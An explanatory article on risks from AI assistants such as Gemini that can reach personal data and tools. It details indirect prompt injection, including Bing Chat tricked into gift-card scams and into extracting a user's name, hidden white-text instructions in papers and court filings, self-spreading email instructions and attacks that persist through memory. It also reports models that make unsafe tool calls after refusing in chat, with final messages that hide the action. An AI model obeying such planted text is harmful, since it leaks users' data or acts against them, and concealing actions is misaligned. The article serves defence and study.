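# Content and usage risks in AI assistants with access to personal data and tools

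## How an assistant uses personal data and tools

An AI assistant is a product that uses a language model to answer requests and can use a person's data and tools. The first chatbots mostly returned text. Current assistants can search a mailbox, open a website under the user's login, add an event to a calendar or pay for groceries. Companies tend to call an assistant an "agent" when it carries out several such steps on its own. Google launched its assistant as Bard in March 2023 and renamed it Gemini in February 2024. Meta and OpenAI released competing personal assistants, Muse and Dots, in September 2026, according to CBS News' *Google launches Gemini AI workplace agent that can write code* (2026). These assistants can cause harm through what they tell the user (content risk) or through how their access to data and tools is used (usage risk).

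### From language model to assistant

A language model is a program that learns from a large body of text to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a sequence. In an example from Google's *An overview of the Gemini app* (current version July 2024), the model learns that "peanut butter and" is more likely to be followed by "jelly" than by "shoelace". Developers let the program sometimes pick a somewhat less likely word, because always picking the most likely one makes answers dull. As a result, the same question can produce different replies. The model composes a plausible answer instead of looking one up in a database, so the answer can be wrong. Further training, first on examples of excellent answers and then on people's ratings of different answers, pushes the model towards responses that people prefer.

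The model in an AI assistant takes in text (and now images and sound) and puts out text. The software around it does everything else, such as opening a mailbox. *Google's Approach for Secure AI Agents* (Díaz, Kern and Olive, 2025) describes the usual design. The developer writes system instructions, which set out the assistant's purpose, abilities and limits. The software joins these to the user's request, the earlier turns of the conversation and any material it has fetched, and the model works from this combined text, called the context. The developer can mark where each part begins and ends, but current models do not strictly separate them, so they may follow instructions hidden in an email or a web page.

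The context has a maximum size, which developers measure in tokens (words or pieces of words). Google's *Release updates* put Gemini's limit at 32,000 tokens, or around 50 pages, for ordinary users in February 2025, up from 8,000 before July 2024. Paying subscribers had 1 million tokens, or around 1,500 pages, which is enough to hold a large amount of a person's correspondence.

A tool is a function that the model can call to fetch data or to act. To make a tool call, the model writes a short structured request that names the function and supplies the details, such as a mail search for the words "electric bill". The software runs the function and adds the result to the context. The model then makes another call or gives an answer. Díaz and colleagues call this cycle a reasoning loop. A long task may repeat this loop many times, and the plan can change in response to each result.

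Some tools have a narrow, fixed purpose, such as creating a calendar event. Plenty of software offers no such interface, so the model has to click, type and scroll as a person would. Google's *Introducing the Gemini 2.5 Computer Use model* describes a specialised model built for this purpose. On a Mac, Gemini does this from screenshots, according to Engadget's *Google boosts Gemini's ability to do 'repetitive tasks' on its Mac app*, so anything visible in the window can enter the context, including content unrelated to the task.

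Memory is information the assistant keeps from one conversation to the next. The software can store text and add the relevant parts to later contexts without changing the model. Google's *Put Gemini to work for you*, the post that launched Gemini's multi-step tasks in November 2026, gives a simple example of an assistant using stored personal information. Its writer asked Gemini to book a service for "our minivan" at one of the two nearest dealerships, without specifying the car model or the town. Gemini filled in a 2019 Honda Odyssey and the home address using Personal Intelligence, a feature that draws on the user's Google apps.

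Finally, the assistant displays its answer. In the July 2024 design, Gemini drafted several versions of a reply, checked them against Google's content policies, ranked them and showed the best. The app then turns the model's text into a formatted page with links and images. To show an image from the web, an app may have to fetch it from the address in the text, so displaying an answer can mean contacting an outside server.

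### The $389 electricity bill

The launch post also gives Google's fullest example of the new tasks. Its writer asked Gemini to find the cause of a surprise $389 electricity bill, using past statements in the writer's email and the utility's website. Google's *How Gemini's defense-in-depth approach works* goes through the technical steps of the same request in order. Both are Google's accounts of its own product, so they describe its intended design better than its reliability. Google admits in the launch post that some tasks don't finish or don't produce the intended result.

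Before the user types anything, the context holds the system instructions and perhaps some stored facts about the household. The user's request adds a sentence or two, and the model drafts a plan from all of this. Google does not publish the plan, but the later steps suggest that it is roughly to find the old statements, get the detailed usage from the utility, and compare the two. The plan is then added to the context. Nothing has happened outside the assistant at this point, and planning does not require anyone's permission.

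The assistant next searches the user's email. Because the user has connected the account, Gmail returns the same messages it would return to the account's owner. The billing emails are the first text in the context that the user did not write. The utility wrote the bills, and a search for "electric bill" could also return an advertisement or a message from a stranger. All of this, even a genuine bill, is untrusted content, meaning material the assistant reads that someone other than the user may have written.

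Gemini then opens the utility's website in a browser that runs on Google's servers. In the technical account, it stops at the sign-in page and hands the live browser to the user, who signs in and hands it back. In the launch post, Gemini instead has access through Google Password Manager, which can fill in a saved login on sites the user approves without, according to Google, exposing the password in the chat or to the models. Either way, the pages behind the login (rate plans, usage records, statements as PDF files) can now enter the context. Gemini is also now acting as the customer of a company unrelated to Google, and a customer's login allows more than reading. For example, Google mentions that the user might later ask Gemini to log back in and switch the household to an off-peak rate plan.

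Gemini analyzes the data by writing and running small programs that extract the figures from the PDFs and match hourly usage with the hours when the utility charges its peak price. The programs run on an isolated machine in Google's cloud, and their results go back into the context. Gemini needs no further access to the user's accounts for this, only the ability to run code and edit files on that machine. The cause was the heat pump, which was switching on around 4 p.m., in the middle of peak pricing. Google does not explain how the model identified the heat pump. Hourly figures normally show when a household draws power but not which appliance draws it, so the model either had other information or made a reasonable guess.

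The answer appears in the app, where the user can check it against the statements, though many users might not. According to the launch post, neither spouse would ever have caught the pattern by going through the PDFs and emails themselves.

After answering, Gemini can compare rate plans or draft a message to the utility without asking. Switching the plan would change the household's contract with the utility in the customer's name, and Google says that Gemini pauses for explicit confirmation before actions with real-world impact. The login that lets Gemini read the household's past usage also lets it change what the household pays.

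### What Gemini could reach, from 2023 to 2026

The bill example combines kinds of access that Google added one by one over three and a half years. Most of the dates below come from Google's *Release updates* up to March 2025 and its *Release Notes* after that. The November 2026 entries come from Google's launch post and its announcement *Let Gemini tackle repetitive chores on your Mac*. The dates for home devices come from the technology press, in Webster's *Google Expands Smart Home Control for Android Users with Gemini App Integration* (2024) and Android Authority's *Google Home Gemini extension rolls out to everyone* (2025).

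| Date | New reach | First users |
|---|---|---|
| 23 May 2023 | Images from Google Search | Users of Bard in English |
| 19 September 2023 | Gmail, Docs and Drive; also Maps, YouTube, flights and hotels | Users of Bard in English |
| 19 November 2024 | Facts the user asks Gemini to save | Paying subscribers, in English |
| 24 January 2025 | Lights, thermostats and other home devices | All users, after a preview from 31 October 2024 |
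| 12 February 2025 | Past chats | Paying subscribers, in English |
| 3 March 2025 | Phone calls, messages, WhatsApp and device settings on Android | All Gemini countries and languages |
| 20 May 2025 | The page open in the Chrome browser | Paying subscribers in the US |
| 18 November 2025 | Multi-step tasks across Gmail, Calendar and a live browser (Gemini Agent) | Top-tier subscribers in the US |
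| 28 January 2026 | Control of the Chrome browser (auto browse) | Paying subscribers in the US |
| 19 May 2026 | An agent that works around the clock (Gemini Spark) | Testers, then top-tier subscribers in the US |
| 30 June 2026 | Files on the user's Mac, through Spark | Top-tier subscribers, in English |
| 19 November 2026 | Clicking and typing in Mac apps | Mac users in the US, in English |
| November 2026 | Multi-step tasks with logins, payments, calls to businesses and more than 60 connected apps | Free in six countries, with advanced features in the US first |

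The first row dates only the arrival of pictures from Search. Google's overview listed web search among Gemini's sources by July 2024. The Mac row dates the arrival of computer control on Macs, and Engadget noted that PC users already had it.

For the first year and a half, most additions let Gemini read information. The September 2023 release is typical. *Bard can now connect to your Google apps and services* (Pinsky, 2023) gives the example of a trip to the Grand Canyon, where Bard takes the dates from Gmail and then looks up flights, hotels and directions in one conversation. In autumn 2024, Gemini gained more ways to act. It could set reminders and schedule meetings, and soon afterwards it could control devices in the home. Google's help page gives the examples of switching on the lights, starting the vacuum cleaner and changing the thermostat.

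Browser control probably expanded what the assistant could do more than any single app connection did. A home-device tool covers a predefined list of functions, whereas a browser covers much of what the user could do by hand on any website. The audience also grew. Many features began with paying subscribers in the United States, but the November 2026 release was free for what Google called "hundreds of millions of people" across the US, Japan, Korea, Canada, Australia and India.

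### Whose permissions the assistant uses

Permissions determine which data the assistant can fetch and which actions it can take. A personal assistant normally has none of its own. Díaz and colleagues describe agents as typically acting as proxies for people and inheriting their privileges. In the electricity bill example, the assistant could open Gmail because the account was the user's, and the utility's site because the user had signed in. Whoever directs the assistant therefore uses the user's permissions. This is usually the user, but a relative who picks up an unlocked phone would have the same access.

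How much an assistant can access depends on which connections are switched on. In September 2023, the links to Maps, YouTube, flights and hotels were on by default, while the user had to enable Gmail, Docs and Drive. Personal Intelligence, which has let Gemini draw on Gmail, Photos, YouTube and Search since January 2026, is off until the user turns it on and picks the apps. Android Authority's *Google debuts Gemini Agent* (2025) reported that Gemini Agent needs permission for the browser, Gmail or Calendar before it starts. MacRumors' *Google Gemini Spark Comes to Mac With Local File Automation* (2026) reported that users of Spark on the Mac link individual folders and can revoke access at any time.

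These grants are fairly coarse. A user connects a whole Gmail account rather than only the dozen messages from the electricity company. Díaz and colleagues recommend that the system narrow the assistant's powers to fit each request, so that the assistant could not delete files during a creative-writing task, for example.

Some actions require the user's confirmation in addition to standing permissions. Auto browse can log in to sites if it has access to Google Password Manager, but it asks before buying something or posting on social media, as The Independent's *Google Gemini can now do digital chores for you* reported. In the November 2026 release, the user can set a hard spending cap and can mark routine steps, such as adding groceries to a cart, as "Always allow", after which Gemini no longer asks about them. Since June 2025, subscribers have also been able to schedule recurring tasks,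 which run with the user's permissions even when the user isn't watching.

Google's workplace agent of October 2026 is a partial exception. Infobae's *La IA Gemini de Google llega a Gmail, Calendar, Docs, Sheets* (2026) described how it can serve as one person's assistant or join a team as a persistent member with its own identity, email address and storage. Colleagues give it work by adding it to a chat or mentioning it by name. Díaz and colleagues had recommended distinct identities for agents that serve groups, so that one member's request does not expose another member's data. An agent with its own identity does not use one employee's account, but it can still access the context that the team shares, and a colleague who gives it a task uses that access.

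## What content risk and usage risk mean

Content risk comes from what an assistant says or shows to the user. Usage risk comes from how its access is used. Private data may reach someone who should not have it, or the assistant may take a harmful action. If Gemini had blamed the wrong appliance for the $389 electricity bill and the household had replaced a working heat pump, the harm would have come from a wrong answer, which a chatbot with no access to personal data or tools could also have given. If Gemini had instead switched the rate plan without being asked, the harm would have been the change to the household's contract, even if everything on the screen was true.

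The person harmed may not be the user. For example, a guide to building a weapon endangers other people, and an email sent from the user's account can expose a colleague's secrets.

Content risk and usage risk are working categories, not an established standard, and other writers divide the subject differently. OpenAI's *Safety in building agents*, a guide for developers, separates prompt injection, a method of attack, from private data leakage, a kind of harm. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *Artificial intelligence assistants agents* lists exposed information, unsafe tool use, unintended actions and harmful material that stays in memory. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* includes emotional dependence on assistants and effects on the whole economy. These last two risks fit poorly under either content or usage because they can arise without any single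 answer or action being harmful.

Distinguishing content risk from usage risk is useful mainly because they call for different checks. A reviewer can often spot a dangerous answer by reading it, but to judge an action, the reviewer also has to know whose data it involves, who receives the data and who agreed to the action.

### Google's two policies

Google's *Policy guidelines for the Gemini app* list six kinds of output that Gemini should avoid:

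- threats to child safety
- dangerous activities, such as instructions for self-harm or for building weapons
- violence and gore
- factual errors that could seriously harm someone's health, safety or finances
- harassment, incitement and discrimination
- sexually explicit material

Google's guidelines for Gemini are a list of content risks. Each of the six rules begins "Gemini should not generate", and none covers deleting the wrong file or sending a harmless document to the wrong person. Google adds that context matters, but its examples are educational, documentary, artistic and scientific uses of the material.

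A second document, Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024), applies to the user. Some of its bans, such as those on hate speech and pornography, overlap with the guidelines. Others cover conduct, such as tracking people without their consent, or letting software make decisions without human supervision that damage someone's rights in areas like employment or housing. Google introduces both of these as examples of "generating or distributing content", but that phrase fits poorly because tracking someone is an action, which an assistant with the right tools could carry out. The wording may still centre on content because Google last modified the policy in December 2024, eleven months before it released Gemini Agent.

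Several of the bans cover both content risk and usage risk. For example, an assistant produces content when it writes a fraudulent email, and it uses its access when it sends that email to a thousand addresses from a connected account.

Google's *AI responsibility update 2026* (2026) presents the two documents together as protection against harmful outputs and misuse, but they leave a gap. If an honest user makes a reasonable request and the assistant deletes the wrong folder, the user has broken no rule and Gemini has generated nothing on the list of six. Google covers that kind of failure in its security documents.

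### Safety, security and Google's two agent risks

*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, draws a related distinction between safety and security. It defines safety as ensuring that a model's outputs match the developer's intended values and avoid harmful content, such as hate speech or misinformation. Safety problems in this sense typically involve no outside party. Security means protecting the model from deliberate manipulation by an adversary. In the paper's analogy, how often a battery fails is a matter of safety, and how easily someone can make it fail from a distance is a matter of security.

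Safety in this sense mostly concerns content, and many security failures cause usage harms, but the distinction between safety and security is not the same as the one between content and usage. Shi and colleagues separate safety from security mainly by whether there is an adversary. If an attacker gets the assistant to display a lie, the security failure causes a content harm. An assistant that deletes the wrong folder by mistake causes a usage harm with no attacker involved.

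Shi and colleagues also explain why testing a model for safety doesn't show that it is secure. Even a perfectly safe model could obey instructions hidden in an email (indirect prompt injection), because a request to forward some messages looks legitimate to the model. Security also needs different tests. A racist sentence can be written in many ways, so a tester can grade a model's output as more or less harmful. In the data-theft tests, an attack succeeded only if the model called a particular function with the private data in it. Harmfulness scores couldn't help improve these attacks, so the researchers measured how close the output came to the exact function call.

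Google's two risks for agents, which Díaz and colleagues call "rogue actions" and "sensitive data disclosure", are both usage risks. Google's *Agent Risk Self Assessment* defines a rogue action as an operation that does not match the user's intent, whether through the model's own error or through injected instructions. A plainer name is "unauthorised action", meaning one the user did not ask for or would not have approved. Sensitive data disclosure means revealing private information to people who have no right to it, and a single email can be both a rogue action and a disclosure.

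Usage risk is slightly wider than these two definitions. If a user tells an assistant to send spam, sending it is what the user intended, so the action isn't rogue under the self-assessment's wording. Díaz and colleagues' definition covers it because they include actions that violate policy. According to Google, upfront checks in the November 2026 version of Gemini block spam, unauthorised web scraping and bulk purchasing.

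### Who or what starts the harm

Safety problems can also be sorted by who causes them, as Stamos does in *AI Safety Part I* for a Stanford course. With assistants, most problems come from the user, an outsider or the assistant's own error. Combining these three origins with the two kinds of harm gives six categories.

| Origin | Content harm | Usage harm |
|---|---|---|
| The user | The user asks for a guide to building a weapon and gets one | The user has the assistant send spam to thousands of people |
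| An outsider | Hidden text in an email makes the assistant show a false security warning | Hidden text in an email makes the assistant forward private messages to the attacker |
| The assistant's own error | The assistant gives medical advice that contradicts established evidence | The assistant misreads a button on a website and buys something by accident |

Most discussion of hidden instructions concerns stolen data, so the cell for content risk from outsiders is easy to overlook. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre's *General AI security for everyday users* notes that hidden instructions matter most when the AI is connected to files or tools, but can also mislead people into sharing more than they should.

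The rows are less distinct than the columns. Hidden instructions work only if the model mistakenly follows them, so an attack always involves an error too. The table lists such cases under the outsider because the outsider intended the harm.

### Three hard cases

Suppose an assistant writes an accurate, polite and well-written summary of a confidential meeting and sends it to a stranger. The summary would have been useful to anyone who attended, and the harm comes entirely from who received it. This makes it a usage harm, specifically a disclosure. If the user typed the wrong address and the assistant followed the instruction, it is still a disclosure, but it originates with the user instead of the assistant.

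The second case is harder to classify. An outsider's hidden text makes the assistant display a warning that the user's account has been compromised, with a phone number to call. The user calls and reads out a password. This is a content harm because the user was harmed by believing what was on the screen, which could also have happened after pasting the attacker's text into a chatbot with no tools. The assistant disclosed nothing and took no action in the user's name. The case resembles usage risk because the result looks like an account break-in, and the attacker may well have reached the assistant through its access to the user's email. It would also be a usage harm if the alarmed user told the assistant to send the password to the "support team" and it did.

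The third case comes from Díaz and colleagues. A user says "email Mike about the project update", and the assistant emails the wrong Mike. There is no attacker, and the message may be accurate. The user authorised an email, but not to this recipient, so this is a usage harm caused by the assistant's own error. Díaz and colleagues list it under rogue actions, although the damage they describe is the sharing of sensitive information. It fits Shi and colleagues' definitions less well, since the message contains no harmful content and nobody manipulated the model.

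### Why content filters cannot remove usage risk

A content filter is a program that checks whether text going into or coming out of a model is acceptable. The filter can itself be a language model. Google Cloud's *Safety (Responsible AI)* describes using a second model to label content safe or unsafe according to the developer's policies.

Filters suit material that is harmful no matter who has it. AI Snake Oil's *AI safety is not a model property*, by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives child sexual abuse material as an example. Most of what an assistant handles in a mailbox isn't like that. An email containing a company's unreleased quarterly results is harmless if it goes to the company's financial controller, but the same email is a serious leak if it goes to an outside investor.

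Let *h*(*t*, *r*, *a*) equal 1 if sending text *t* to recipient *r* with authorisation *a* is harmful, and 0 otherwise. A filter that receives only the text computes *f*(*t*). For the quarterly results, *h* is 0 for the controller and 1 for the investor, but *f*(*t*) is the same for both. The filter therefore either blocks the legitimate email or lets the leak through. A more accurate text filter would not help, because the text doesn't contain the information that separates the two cases.

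Narayanan and Kapoor make a similar argument about phishing, in which a fraudulent email lures someone into clicking a link or opening an attachment. They describe phishing emails as "just regular emails" because the malicious part is the linked page or the attachment, which the model writing the email isn't given. A model could therefore refuse all phishing only by refusing to write emails. Their essay is mainly about deliberate misuse, and AI Snake Oil presents the argument as weaker for accidents and prompt injection. A reply, *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, objects to blanket statements and argues that some safety measures belong in the model. That is compatible with the narrower claim here that filters can reduce usage risk, for instance by catching a passport number in an outgoing message, but can't remove it.

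Content risk can also depend on context the model can't see. A false security warning can have the same wording as a genuine one. Narayanan and Kapoor originally listed non-consensual intimate images among the things a model could recognise as harmful in themselves, then withdrew the example after a reader pointed out that the model can't tell whether the person pictured consented.

A model trained to refuse harmful requests in conversation can still act on them when it has tools. *Behavior Beyond Text* (Gupta, Saha and colleagues, 2026) tested five open models on matched versions of the same harmful requests, first as plain chat and then with tools available. Under ordinary prompting, between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model refused in chat led to an unsafe tool call, with Google's Gemma 3 at 13%. The models are fairly small or old by late 2026. The second version of each request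 also explicitly mentioned the tools, so some of the difference in behavior may come from the wording.

Cartagena and Teixeira (2026), in *Mind the GAP*, found something similar in six larger models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sometimes a model refused in its final message after already attempting the forbidden action. This happened 219 times even when the system instructions told the model to check authorisation first. In most test settings, any call to a data tool counted as forbidden, so in some of these cases the model may have fetched records and then sensibly declined to reveal them. Even so, someone reading only the final message would have missed the tool call.

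### What if the filter had the context?

A filter need not be limited to text. Developers could also give it the recipient's identity, the user's request and the company's rules. Google already sells such a check. Its "semantic governance policies", released as a preview in November 2026, use a language model to check, before each tool call runs, that it matches the user's request and doesn't break rules the company has written in plain language. UMass Amherst's *Bagdasarian's Contextual Agent Security Adopted in Google Cloud Gemini Enterprise* credits the design to Eugene Bagdasarian and Lillian Tsai.

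The quarterly results example is Google's, and Help Net Security's *Google's semantic governance policies can block an AI agent's tool call* (2026) describes it. The check allows the email to the controller and blocks the one to the investor. When the agent reads hidden instructions in a planning document and then tries to delete draft emails, the check blocks that too, because the user never asked for a deletion.

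By this point, though, the check is deciding whether a particular action is permitted rather than judging content, and it can only be as good as its information about what is permitted. Help Net Security quotes a Google engineer's advice to put facts such as the earnings date in the agent's instructions, because the judge works only from the conversation, those instructions and the company's policies. The engineer also warns that the judge's verdicts "may vary" because a language model produces them. Attackers can also try to mislead the judge. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) compares spotting a well-written injection to spotting a lie, often without the necessary context, and recommends limiting the damage a successful attack can do.

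Sometimes only the user knows the missing fact. If a user who knows two Mikes says "email Mike", an email to either one matches the request. Even a judge that sees the whole conversation may be unable to tell which one the user meant, so the assistant has to ask. According to Help Net Security's *Google mandates MCP or CLI access for Workspace AI agents* (2026), Google's new connections for outside agents require the user to confirm before an agent sends an email or changes who can open a file. This confirmation helps with the two Mikes only if it shows enough to tell them apart, such as the full address, and the user reads it.

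## Instructions hidden in what the assistant reads

Indirect prompt injection means placing instructions in untrusted content so that an assistant follows them as if they came from the user. It can make the assistant show a false warning, which is a content harm, or forward private messages, which is a usage harm.

David C, in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, dates the name "prompt injection" to 2022. A few months later, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) described indirect prompt injection in *Not what you've signed up for*, pointing out that someone other than the user could give the instructions. Google's *How we estimate the risk from prompt injection attacks on AI systems* credits the term to "Kai Greshake and the NVIDIA team", but the paper came from Saarland University, the CISPA Helmholtz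 Center for Information Security and a firm called sequire technology.

Greshake and colleagues tested hidden instructions on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, which could read whatever page the user had open. They put the instructions in a part of the page that browsers do not display. In one test, Bing Chat told the user that they had won a gift card and needed to verify their account, adding that the offer would soon expire. In another, the hidden text told it to find out the user's real name without raising suspicion. A researcher playing the user asked about tomorrow's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and job. When it learned that the user was a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under their real name. It later offered a link containing the name, which could send the name to the attacker if the user clicked. The hidden text had set only the goal,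 and the model made up the conversation. This attack used content to extract private data, so it falls under both kinds of risk.

### Direct injection and jailbreaks

Shi and colleagues define a direct prompt injection as one in which the user deliberately gives the model malicious input. A jailbreak is a direct injection meant to get past the model's safety rules, for example to obtain a guide to building a weapon. In an indirect injection, such as one hidden in a stranger's email, the user is normally the victim and the attacker may never open the app. Suspending the user's account would therefore stop a jailbreaker but not an indirect injection.

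The same text can be typed into a chat as a jailbreak or hidden in content the assistant reads. Microsoft filtered what users typed into Bing Chat, and the session ended when someone entered a jailbreak. But Greshake and colleagues found that Bing Chat followed such text when it came from a web page.

Text that the user pastes in is harder to classify. Greshake and colleagues describe an attack in which a web page adds instructions to whatever the user copies from it, and the user pastes the result into a chatbot without noticing. The instructions arrive in the user's own message, so a safeguard that trusts everything in the chat box would miss them. In terms of who is harmed, however, the attack is much closer to indirect injection.

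### A formal threat model

A threat model sets out what an attacker wants, knows and can do. Shi and colleagues' version describes an attack that unfolds over several steps. The user makes a harmless request, the model calls a tool to fetch some data, and the data brings the attacker's text into the context. The model's next output is then

`y = M(combine(x_user, d_priv, x_adv))`

Their main example is an email that seeks the user's passport number.

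| Symbol | Meaning | In the passport example |
|---|---|---|
| `x_user` | The user's request | "Summarize my last email" |
| `d_priv` | Private data already in the context | The passport number, which came up earlier in the conversation |
| `x_adv` | The attacker's text | Instructions in the latest email |
| `combine` | The step that joins everything into one prompt | The conversation, followed by the request and the email |
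| `M` | The model | Gemini |
| `y` | The model's output | A summary, or a call to the tool that sends email |

The attacker controls only `x_adv`. The attack succeeds if `y` contains a particular tool call that includes the private data, in this example an email to the attacker's address with the passport number in the body. Shi and colleagues define `A(y, d_priv)` as 1 if the attack succeeds and 0 if it fails.

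The attacker has to write the email before knowing what the passport number is or exactly what the user will ask. The best they can do is to choose the text that works most often:

`choose x_adv to maximise E[A(M(combine(x_user, d_priv, x_adv)), d_priv)]`

`E` is the expected value, the average over all the requests and private data that the attacker might encounter, weighted by how likely each one is. If the text would work on 30% of them, weighted this way, the expected value is 0.3. An attacker may be able to guess some of the requests, since many people regularly ask for a summary of their unread emails.

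Nobody can calculate that average exactly, because nobody has a list of everyone's secrets and requests, but an attacker can estimate it from invented ones. Shi and colleagues built 2,000 prompts for each scenario, each with its own made-up conversation and private value. They used some to improve the attack and others to test it. Against Gemini 2.0 without any defences, at least one of their three automated methods always found a text that worked on more than 70% of the unseen conversations. This is little evidence about today's Gemini, which is newer and has several layers of protection, but it shows that a single text can work on people the attacker knows nothing about.

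Shi and colleagues treat such universal attacks as the most worrying case because they take little work per victim. To write an email that fools one person, an attacker must research that person, but a universal email can be written once and sent to everybody. The expected number of victims is roughly *nqp*, where *n* is the number of people who receive the text, *q* is the chance that their assistant reads it, and *p* is the chance that the attack then succeeds. If a million people receive the email, a tenth of their assistants read it and the attack works 1% of the time, it still has 1,000 victims. Shi and colleagues' tests always assume that the assistant reads the text (*q* = 1), so their success rates estimate only *p*.

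Sending the same text to a million inboxes also makes the attack easier for an email provider to notice. The attacker can respond by varying the wording, and one of Shi and colleagues' methods could turn a few successful attacks into many thousands of variants.

With small changes, the model also covers other goals. In Shi and colleagues' calendar scenario, the attacker shares an event with the user, who asks the assistant to summarize it. The assistant then writes the private data into the event's description, where the attacker can presumably read it. They also tested attacks that trigger payments. For a content harm, `A` would check for the attacker's false statement in the answer instead of a tool call.

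### Why models follow text they should only read

The `combine` step causes the problem because it turns the system instructions, the request and the email into one sequence of tokens. As David C puts it, there is "only ever 'next token'" inside a language model. Developers can train the model to prioritize text outside the markers around the email. This makes the model less likely to follow the email's instructions, but it still might, because it processes the markers as text too.

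An assistant can't ignore every instruction in the material it reads. A user might ask it to pay an invoice by following the payment details, or to do what a colleague asked for in an email. Whether the assistant should follow an instruction depends on what the user wanted, and the user may have said very little about that.

In a small experiment described in *The Attack That Arrived as a Footnote* (Howard, 2026), two assistants followed a hidden instruction that didn't look like an attack. Howard gave the assistants, Claude and Codex, an algebra quiz as a PDF and asked for complete worked answers. One version of the quiz contained an extra problem that was invisible on the page but present in the file's text. Both assistants noticed something odd about the document but solved the extra problem anyway. It didn't need to tell them to disregard the user, only to look like part of the assignment.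 The test was informal and the hidden instruction was harmless, so it doesn't show that either assistant would have sent someone's passport number to a stranger.

Shi and colleagues found that models that were better at following instructions were in some cases easier to attack. A weak model may resist an injection only because it can't carry out the steps.

### The comparison with database injection

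Software engineers have met a similar problem before, called SQL injection. Many websites keep their data in a database and give it commands in a language called SQL. Suppose a site looks up customers by name, and its program builds each command by pasting in whatever the visitor typed. An attacker can type a name followed by a piece of SQL, which the database then runs as part of the command. This might return every customer's record or delete them all.

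The standard fix is the parameterised query. The program gives the database a command with a placeholder for the name, and supplies the name separately. Because the command is already fixed, the database can only compare the name with its records, even if a visitor types SQL into the box.

Prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that both mix a program's own instructions with a stranger's text. David C argues that the comparison is dangerous because it suggests that the same kind of fix is available. Parameterised queries work because a database handles commands and values separately, but a language model has no equivalent separation. Its developer can label some text as data, but the model processes the label and the text in the same way as everything else.

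The comparison with SQL injection also fails for detecting attacks. SQL has a fixed grammar, so a program can determine whether a piece of text would change a command, but an English instruction can take countless forms. A filter that blocks the best-known phrases will miss the rest, and David C warns against relying on one.

David C's preferred comparison is the "confused deputy", an older idea in computer security. A deputy is a program with more authority than the people it deals with, and it is confused when one of them gets it to use that authority for them. An assistant fits this description well because it has the user's permissions and reads messages from people who don't. Engineers can usually fix an ordinary confused deputy, but David C calls a language model "inherently confusable" and thinks developers should plan for some attacks to succeed.

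David C predicts that there is a good chance nobody will ever fix prompt injection as thoroughly as SQL injection. Google's security staff take a similar view. In *Google Workspace's continuous approach to mitigating indirect prompt injections*, Gavish (2026) writes that it is not a problem "you 'solve' and move on". Google also accepts that system instructions alone cannot solve it and that no detector catches every attempt. Developers can still limit what the assistant can do after it reads a stranger's text, even if they cannot make the model immune.

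### Routes into the context

An attacker needs a place to write that the assistant will later read. The table lists the main candidates.

| Route | What an outsider can write | What brings it into the context |
|---|---|---|
| Email | The subject and body of a message | The user asks about recent mail |
| Calendar invitation | The title and description of an event | The user asks what is on this week |
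| Shared file | The file's name and contents | The user asks about the file or searches a folder |
| Web page | The page, or a comment on it | The assistant searches the web or opens the page |
| Notification | The preview of an incoming message | The assistant takes a screenshot while the preview is showing |
| Search history | Searches that a malicious page makes the user's browser run | The assistant uses the history to personalise an answer |
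| Log | Details that a visitor's software sends to a website | The user asks the assistant to explain an error |

The last three are inferences from how these systems work, and the evidence for the other four is better. The closest evidence for notifications is Google's advice to developers whose agents operate a computer, as described in Search Engine Journal's *Google Gemini Can Now Control Your Computer*. Google warns about untrusted content on screens and separately notes that unexpected notifications can confuse the model.

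Email is the easiest route for a stranger, who needs only an address. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda has found phishing emails designed to manipulate both the recipient and their AI assistant. Attackers can also put instructions in short fields. Nassi, Cohen and Yair used email subjects, event titles and shared file names to attack Gemini, and in some cases got it to operate appliances in the user's home.

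Hidden instructions have also become common in documents that people send to institutions. Search Engine Journal's *Prompt Injections Just Proved Something SEO Has Known For 25 Years* lists several cases. In 2025, reporters found academic manuscripts with hidden text telling AI reviewers to give only positive reviews. A 2026 study of 196,682 résumés found hidden instructions in about 1% of them. In July 2026, a man suing a surgery group in Connecticut filed a motion with instructions in tiny white type for any AI that processed it to agree with him, and the court sanctioned him. These instructions were meant to win a favourable judgement rather than to obtain anyone's data, so the risk was a false or biased answer.

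Besides using white type, attackers hide text from people by shrinking it to a single pixel, making it nearly transparent, or putting it in a page's comments and metadata, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* (2026). They don't always need to hide it, because users will often miss an instruction in plain view at the bottom of a long document, particularly if they asked for a summary to avoid reading the document.

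Greshake and colleagues showed in 2023 that images and code can also contain instructions. Google's *How Gemini Apps help protect users from malicious content & prompt injection* advises caution with shared Gemini chats and with small web apps that other people have made in Gemini. A short instruction can also tell the assistant to fetch a longer one, so the email need not contain the whole attack.

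Hidden instructions can spread from one assistant to another, much as a worm spreads between computers. Greshake and colleagues built a test assistant that could read email, look up contacts and send messages. An email contained an instruction, written in English, to forward that email to the people in the user's address book, whose own assistants might then do the same.

All of these routes depend on the assistant reading the text, but Gavish notes that an injection may be possible without any direct input from the user. For example, a scheduled task that summarises the inbox every morning will read whatever arrived overnight.

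### How memory carries an instruction forward

Most injections end with the conversation because a new one starts without the injected instruction in its context. Until then, the assistant may keep following it, as Bing Chat generally did for the rest of the session. An assistant with memory can carry the injection into a later conversation if it saves the attacker's text, or something derived from it, and adds it to the new context.

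Greshake and colleagues showed that an attack can survive a reset if the assistant can save notes. Their test assistant read a malicious text with instructions to store part of the attack in its notes. After the researchers reset it, the assistant behaved normally until the user asked it to look up the previous conversation. It then read the note and began following the attacker's instructions again. The instruction was to talk like a pirate, but the researchers point out that it could have been worse.

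An attacker may only need to plant a false fact in the assistant's memory, not a command. Díaz and colleagues give the example of an assistant that summarises a malicious document and saves a "fact" from it, which then affects unrelated conversations. The summary may no longer contain anything that looks like an instruction. Unless the software records where the fact came from, the fact will later appear in the assistant's context alongside things the user asked it to remember. The user would also struggle to trace a strange answer in June to a document from March.

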